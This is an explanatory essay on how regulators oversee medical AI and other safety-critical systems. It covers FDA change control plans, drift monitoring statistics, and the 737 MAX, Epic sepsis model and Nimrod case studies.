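An American manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It can get permission for specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), divides the plan into three parts.

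In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes and states how often it expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a model in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) within a set margin of the original.

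The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update, including what it will tell users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original prevents the gradual decline that can occur along a chain of 510(k) devices. If a version fails for reasons the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change.

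In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together, for example if one makes an alarm more sensitive and the other connects it to a noisier sensor.

A plan does not cover every improvement that retraining produces. In a variation on the intensive-care example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Selling a device after departing from the plan is generally illegal.

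The FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main review routes, according to Healthcare Dive, but most AI devices do not have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the plans were for radiology devices. These figures count authorised plans, some of which may never have been used.

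Plans are harder to write for generative AI because there is often no single correct answer to score its output against. Some developers use a second AI model as a judge to decide which update is better. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the paper suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices, but does not specify what evidence is needed for an update selected by an AI judge. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update. That seems sensible, since a model trained to score well with an AI judge may learn the judge's mistakes.

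### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that can otherwise require a surgical biopsy to confirm. The FDA authorised the software with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the authorised version with its successor. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria, the manufacturer.

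Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is missing, the software falls back on version 1. Under the plan, the researchers had to show that neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model clears) had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
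|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed. Testing both versions on the same patients is efficient because the mix of patients cannot explain any difference in the results. The versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300 patients. The published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones, so even a cautious update that improves the average can be worse for some patients.

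The 10-point margin is wide for a model that finds 41% of cases. By symmetry, if version 2 had found three fewer patients instead of three more, it would also have passed this comparison, though it would probably have failed a separate test of whether sensitivity exceeds 30%. The patients came from registries and trials that ran from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison cannot detect drift since then. Imvaria had also used the same group to support version 1, and testing each further update on it would worsen the problem of reuse. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a new external validation. They used stored scans, so their study does not show how version 2 performs in hospitals.

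### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts this with the American system, which leaves the rules to each sector's agency.

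When the Act's requirements start to apply to medical devices in August 2028, device law will still generally require manufacturers to get their notified body's approval for significant changes. A change that counts as already assessed under the Act may therefore still need that approval.

Britain has no equivalent provision in force, although the MHRA published joint principles for change plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. If the government introduces staged authorisation, it will have to decide whether a retrained model keeps its stage or goes back to an earlier one. British nuclear operators have to classify every modification to their plant by its safety significance, and ONR can require them to get its agreement before they make a serious one. That system can handle planned retraining, but an operator cannot classify a supplier's update it doesn't know about.

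### Keeping the case up to date

A living safety case is one that its owner revises as the system and the evidence change. For a known change, the owner can start with a change-impact assessment, in which engineers list what has changed, the evidence that depends on it, and the claims that depend on that evidence. If the hospital replaces the pump's tubing, the blockage tests need repeating but the sound test does not. If the maker changes the training data, this affects nearly all the evidence about the model. Adelard advises operators to consider the cost of this work while still developing the system, because for some uses the work may be practical only if the system and its surroundings rarely change.

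Other changes go unnoticed unless somebody measures them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. A count of injuries would reveal the problem later and would not identify the mistaken claim. The pump's indicators might look like this, with invented triggers:

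| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects at least 99 of 100 blockages | Blockages that nurses find on hourly checks with no alarm sounding | 4 among the last 100 blockages | Return to the previous version or the old pressure alarm |
| A nurse arrives within four minutes | Time from alarm to button press, from the pump's log | Any response over four minutes | Check staffing and false alarms |
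| Staff leave the volume at its factory setting | Volume setting in the log | Any change | Reset and lock the volume |
| Ward recordings resemble the test recordings | Speed at which pressure rises | Outside the range tested | Repeat the bench tests with the new tubing |

More sensitive triggers find real problems sooner but cause more false alarms. If the pump's maker had 40 indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, it would investigate two false alarms a month on average and might start to ignore alarms. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes current guidance for not specifying how to quantify a device's safety over time. It proposes that regulators set limits on measures such as how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, and review stable systems less often.

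The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for rollback, or returning to an earlier version, in their change plans. Rollback is a good response to a faulty update because the old version already has its own test evidence. It does not help with drift, since the old version would receive the same new inputs. A company that rents a model can roll back only if the supplier still offers the old version. A pump that learns on the ward would need to store copies of its earlier parameters, and someone would have to work out which copy was made before the problem began.

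Companies rarely publish their indicators or what they did after a trigger, so there is little public evidence of how well living safety cases work. The Michigan hospital's decision to switch off its sepsis alert shows that monitoring can lead to action, but frequent false alarms are easier to notice than an increase in the number of patients a model misses.

### How many patients does it take to notice a decline?

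Suppose a cancer-detection model had a sensitivity of 90% when regulators approved it, and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 85%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of confirmed cancer cases it needs is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252

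The square roots measure how much results vary by chance between patients at each level of sensitivity. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% the hospital chose. Among 250 people with cancer, a model with 90% sensitivity misses 25 on average, and one with 85% sensitivity misses 37 or 38. An alarm set at 33 misses would come close to both targets.

If 1% of patients have cancer, the hospital needs about 25,000 patients whose true condition it knows. At 100 scans a week, that takes almost five years. The number depends heavily on the size of the decline:

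| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancer cases needed | Patients needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 | about 7,000 |
| 85% | about 250 | about 25,000 |
| 88% | about 1,470 | about 147,000 |

Several hospitals could pool their results to get an answer sooner, but this might hide a decline at just one of them, perhaps caused by a new scanner. A hospital could also check its results every month instead of waiting until it has them all. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the hospital would need a stricter threshold.

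Late diagnoses cause further delay. If a missed cancer takes a year to cause symptoms, the hospital learns of the model's error a year late. Diagnoses missing from the records are worse, because they can make a declining model appear to improve. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer and the model finds 85. Doctors confirm those 85 by biopsy, but only 3 of the 15 missed patients return with symptoms within the year. The hospital's records then contain 88 cancers, of which the model found 85, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% instead of 85%.

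The hospital can correct for this by fully examining a random sample of the patients the model cleared. But if the model cleared about 9,500 people, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain only one or two of the missed cancers. The estimate would still be very uncertain, and many healthy people would have had extra tests.

Monitoring things that need no diagnosis, such as patients' ages, image brightness or the share of scans that the model flags, is much quicker. A fall in the share flagged from 5% to 4% would usually show up within about 2,700 patients and could warn of a faulty scanner or a new mix of patients. Monitoring that share would not reveal the decline in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, which changes it by only 0.05 percentage points when 1% of patients have cancer. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the drift-detection plans in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. These plans can give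 early warning, but they do not replace the slower work of finding out which patients were ill.

### Should developers freeze their models?

Freezing a model keeps its test report valid. It also prevents the model from diverging from the version that regulators reviewed, a concern that *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises. Every hospital has the same version, investigators can reproduce a mistake, and staff have time to learn the model's weaknesses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most AI devices authorised in the United States use fixed algorithms.

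*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a one-off approval is inadequate because AI models evolve as they encounter new data. But only models that keep learning or are retrained do so. A better argument against freezing a model is that patients, equipment and medical practice change even if the model does not. If drift lowers a frozen cancer detector's sensitivity by one percentage point a year, it will fall from 90% to 85% in five years, and a hospital with 100 scans a week may only just have enough data to notice. Freezing also preserves known errors. If a developer has learned how to detect slow clots, both the developer and patients have a reason to want the pump retrained.

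For most safety-critical uses, the sensible compromise is to keep the model fixed between occasional updates and test each update before release. The FDA's plans allow such updates without a new submission each time. They can also cover continuous learning in principle, but *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that regulators designed approval for "a frozen artifact". The update schedule should depend on how fast the model's surroundings change and how quickly the developer can gather new evidence. The hospital would need about five years to detect a five-point fall in a cancer detector's performance, and a developer that released a new version every month would produce about 60 versions in that time.

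## Can a regulator rely on the developer's own evidence?

Regulators work mostly from what the company sends them, because evidence from use comes too late for an approval. A hospital, for example, may need five years of results to notice a decline. An aircraft maker runs its own test flights, a device manufacturer commissions its own clinical study, and the operator of a British nuclear plant writes its own safety case. Assessors read the results, ask questions and examine samples, but they seldom repeat a test.

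Regulators have good reasons to rely on the developer's evidence. The company's engineers know why they chose a particular sensor, which a visiting inspector might take months to learn. Repeating the developer's tests would also be expensive. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and repeating the tests at $500,000 per device would have cost $84 million.

The law also gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, since they are responsible for accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that a nuclear operator with inadequate security can be liable even for harm that outsiders cause. But American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry, so an operator would not bear the full cost of a very large one. Every company also has a reason to finish on time and within budget, which competes with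 its reason to look for mistakes.

### How accurate figures can mislead

Suppose a developer tests its cancer detector at ten hospitals. The average sensitivity is 84%, but at the three best hospitals it is 92%, 91% and 90%. If the developer submits only those three studies, every figure is true, but the average is now 91%. An assessor can discover the omission only by learning about the other seven studies, which is why drug companies have to register most trials publicly before the results are known.

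A developer's figures can also mislead because of how the developer defines an error. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software invents something seriously wrong) below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such measures. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, and somebody has to decide which errors are severe. If a tool makes an error in 1 summary in 1,000, and its developer counts 1 error in 100 as severe, the developer can advertise a rate of 1 in 100,000.

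A supplier may refuse to describe its training data in order to protect trade secrets. ONR warned after its second sandbox that intellectual property problems may arise when nuclear operators ask suppliers of AI components or training data for evidence. If a supplier refused, the operator would have to write a safety case for a component it could not examine.

Even full access is of little use to an assessor who doesn't know what to look for. According to ONR, operators and regulators need people who understand both AI and the application. A radiographer may not think to ask whether the test films and the training films came from the same welds, and a data scientist may not know which cracks are dangerous. AI companies can usually pay such people more than a regulator can.

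A company's records are sometimes false. In 2002 the Japanese utility TEPCO admitted that its staff had falsified reactor inspection records over many years. A company can also avoid having to lie about problems by not finding out about them. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though procedures were formally correct.

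### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of this kind in aviation centred on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. An engineer could have read every line of its code, so nobody can blame the failure on a model that was impossible to inspect.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft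 crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) is the fullest account of the certification. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Its harshest judgements therefore come from one party, but it quotes Boeing's own documents for most of the facts below.

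#### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, whom it calls authorised representatives. They check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and an FAA office of some 40 people oversaw them.

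Delegation gives the FAA access to specialists it could not afford to employ. But a representative who raises a problem may delay a project that their own managers are trying to finish. Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing had unusually strong reasons to avoid a finding that pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator training to fly the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so the discount could have reached nearly $400 million.

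#### More authority and a single sensor

Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only if the angle of attack was high and a separate measurement showed strong g-forces. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it act at low speed as well. The tail's stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the most MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without strong g-forces.

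One faulty sensor could now trigger a much larger movement. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had asked whether the system was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after the redesign or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who had approved the change, told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

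#### Four seconds or ten

Boeing was allowed to rely on one sensor because it had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply to failures in that class. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had based this classification on assumptions similar to those in FAA guidance, under which pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. If Boeing had assumed a slower response, it might have had to class the failure as catastrophic and use both sensors.

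The assumption was also easier to meet in Boeing's tests than on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated an unintended movement of the stabiliser, but not the other alarms that a broken sensor sets off. The pilots on those flights had to diagnose the problem amid several confusing warnings.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption that crews would respond quickly enough. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018. Boeing's safety argument therefore required ordinary airline crews to react faster than a professional test pilot had, although one slow response does not show how often they would be too slow.

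#### What the FAA was not told

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond | Nothing, as far as the committee could find, though at least four representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan reported it |
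| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS | Flight-test staff knew, but other important officials did not |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | He did not pass them on |
| August 2017 | Boeing reports to its software supplier that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing acknowledged the problem only after the first crash |

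Boeing did not always break a rule when it withheld information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that the company was not required to share the 10-second result, but argued that it should have been.

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that the redesign had made the system more powerful. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. The only person prosecuted was one of these pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

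The FAA also failed to use information it had. Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while its certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. But AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing never submitted certification documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power, so an FAA engineer would have had to learn of it some other way.

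The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to the auditors, quoted in The Columbian, the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it. Sampling lets a regulator with few staff handle a great deal of evidence, but in this case the company being checked determined which evidence the regulator focused on.

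### The 2020 reforms

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must approve each authorised representative, and managers may not interfere with the representatives' work. For critical new design features, the FAA itself must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the rest of the checking. The FAA told the House committee that Congress has since extended several of the Act's provisions and added annual training for the representatives.

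The 737 MAX 10, the largest version, was the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the programme involved nearly 1,000 test flights and that the aircraft has an improved angle-of-attack system. Any 737 certified from October 2027 must have similar protection, and airlines must update their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2027 (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026), so the new process has no accident record yet.

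The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In July 2026 it decided that Boeing could again issue the final airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certify that a finished aircraft is fit to fly, and are separate from approval of the design. Boeing and government inspectors had done the checks in alternate weeks since the previous September, and had reached similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This is a sensible way to test a delegate, although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own. A similar test would be harder for a design assumption such as the four-second response, because engineers make the assumption once and then build on it for years.

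Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still listed as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology in existing aircraft models. A company adding a machine-learning model to a 30-year-old aircraft type would depend on that rule.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, developed a model to warn hospitals that a patient may have sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic did not need to persuade the FDA first, and there was little independent evidence, so hospitals depended on Epic's own figures for the model's accuracy, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

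This measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. A perfect model has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted only scores calculated before sepsis began, and found an area of 0.63.

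They also looked at what would happen if the hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. Their totals imply these figures:

| | Patient developed sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one who developed sepsis. Doctors had often noticed the illness already, so the alerts were useful for even fewer patients. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model identified 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

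The data came from before the pandemic, so the change in patients that later led the same hospital to switch off its alert cannot explain the result. Much of the gap probably arose because the two sides measured different things. When Wong and colleagues measured how well a score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the area under the curve rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, close to Epic's lower figure. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before use. That objection is fair for the alert threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the area under the curve.

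A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model relied on doctors' own suspicions. The model's inputs included doctors' orders, such as those for antibiotics. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful, it fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

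A weak predictor can still help. In a randomised trial with about 600 patients at an emergency department in Cleveland, staff who saw the model's alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for staff who did not see them. The hospital sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the benefit may have depended on the hospital's procedures as much as on the model.

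Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the role of antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. The Michigan results came from the earlier version and should not count against the newer one. But a hospital that trains its own version also needs its own test, because the developer's average results may not match those at any particular hospital.

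### Published evidence and recalls of AI devices

Outsiders often have little more evidence about the devices that the FDA does review. John Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Nearly half did not describe the study design, and just over half omitted the size of the training sample. More than 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. Six reported a randomised trial, and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. FDA reviewers may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing between two products usually cannot see it.

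Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation and those made by publicly traded companies.

The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. The link with validation is harder to interpret. If 600 of the 950 devices had no clinical validation and accounted for 45 of the 60 recalled devices, the recall rates would be 7.5% without validation and 4.3% with it, a smaller difference than the counts of 45 and 15 suggest. Large companies also sell more devices, which gives users more chances to find faults, and a careful company may recall a product that another would leave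 on sale. The study therefore gives regulators a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show how many recalls that evidence would prevent.

### Ways to check the developer

Regulators and buyers have several ways to reduce their dependence on the developer, and each gives them a different view of the product:

| Remedy | Who pays | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligent customer | The buyer | Performance on the buyer's own site, and whatever the supplier agrees to show |
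| A third-party certifier | Usually the manufacturer | Documents, staff and factories, and sometimes the product |
| A regulator's test on withheld data | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The model's answers to new cases, but not how it reaches them |
| Contractual access to data and logs | The buyer, through the price | The records that the contract lists |
| A duty to report incidents | The companies and hospitals that file reports, and the regulator that analyses them | Failures that somebody recognised |

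#### Intelligent customers

ONR expects a nuclear operator to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge what it buys from a contractor. For AI, this means understanding how the model can fail and whether it suits the plant. ONR admits that these skills are scarce in the nuclear industry. An operator may delegate some oversight to its suppliers, but it stays legally accountable. ONR advises operators to agree with suppliers early on evidence and updates.

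In the Michigan study, a hospital with its own researchers and records found a weakness that the supplier's figures had not shown. Few of the other hospitals that bought the model could have done the same, and it would have been wasteful for all of them to try. Large organisations can also fail to check a supplier's evidence properly, as the British Ministry of Defence did with its Nimrod aircraft.

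#### Third-party certifiers

A certifier can build up expertise and spread the cost over many clients, but it depends on those clients for its income. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The manufacturer knew about inspections in advance and hid the evidence before they took place. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, although the company maintained that it too was a victim of the fraud. European law now requires such certifiers, known as notified bodies, to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

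The best evidence on who should pay the certifier comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of payment. An AI model is also harder to measure than a chimney's emissions. But a regulator could copy the whole arrangement, by collecting fees from manufacturers and choosing the certifier itself.

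#### Tests on withheld data

A developer cannot select favorable cases if somebody else holds the test set. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) used images from nearly 24,000 American veterans to test seven systems that screen for diabetic eye disease. Sensitivity ranged from about 51% to 86%. Five of the 23 invited companies took part, and a company that expected a poor result had good reason to decline. The researchers also agreed not to reveal which system was which, so a hospital could not use the results to choose one.

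A regulator could require developers to take part in independent tests and publish the results with their names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already publishes named results for face recognition, though developers take part voluntarily. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers have never seen. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some ethnic groups than in others.

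Testing on secret data held by the regulator seems the most promising remedy for a model with one narrow task, such as reading scans, because it measures the product directly and the developer does not have to disclose secrets. It is less suitable for a model in a nuclear plant, where each site may need its own test set. The regulator must also keep the data secret, replace it regularly, limit how many versions each developer may submit, and pay experts to label the data.

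#### Access to data and logs

A buyer can ask for a contract clause that gives it access to training data, a record of each version and logs of what the model did. An operator needs the version record to notice an unannounced update, and an investigator needs the logs to reconstruct an accident. The buyer's bargaining power matters more than the wording of the clause, so a national health service may get this access when a small hospital cannot.

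Evidence for such clauses comes mainly from cases where someone lacked the records or did not use them. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system built and run by Fujitsu. Fujitsu kept detailed audit records, but its contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year without paying more, and the Post Office did not routinely obtain the records before accusing people. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. A right to see logs is therefore of limited value if requests cost money and the buyer would rather not know what the logs show.

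#### Incident reports

Incident reports, which come from people who did not design the product, have exposed faults that approval missed. The FDA received 56,000 reports about infusion pumps, which led it to demand safety cases for the devices. American airlines also share routine data. They have voluntarily given the FAA more than 30 million digital flight records, which it can search for warning signs before an accident.

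The method works less well for AI that gives advice, because missed diagnoses often go unnoticed. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 adverse event reports for the 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of devices. The other devices probably made more mistakes than the reports show.

A report also has to contain the right detail. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and the crew regained control by using switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches, and the next crew did not know about it.

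The regulator then has to act on what it learns. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. It allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

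## Do safety cases make systems safer?

The Royal Air Force had a completed safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review*, which he published in October 2009, covers the fire and the safety case that should have prevented it.

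### The Nimrod safety case

A pipe carrying hot engine air ran through a compartment low in the Nimrod's fuselage, where fuel could reach it. Engineers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. XV230 had just refuelled from a tanker when the fire started. Haddon-Cave concluded that surplus fuel had most probably overflowed through a valve, run back along the fuselage and seeped into the compartment. If so, no part of the aircraft had broken, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out, and engineers who looked only for components that could fail would have missed the danger.

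From September 2002, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

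BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

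Several statements in the safety case were also wrong:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections of pipe had none |
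| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 about once a fortnight on operational aircraft |

A mechanic or a crew member could have corrected most of these errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the refuelling equipment was much newer than the aircraft and the RAF had been using its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s.

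### Why the review did not abolish safety cases

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he also judged that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He therefore blamed how people had done the work, and recommended that the MOD keep using safety cases but change how it used them. Nobody can test whether a better safety case would have prevented the accident, because even if it had identified the risk, the MOD might have kept the aircraft flying.

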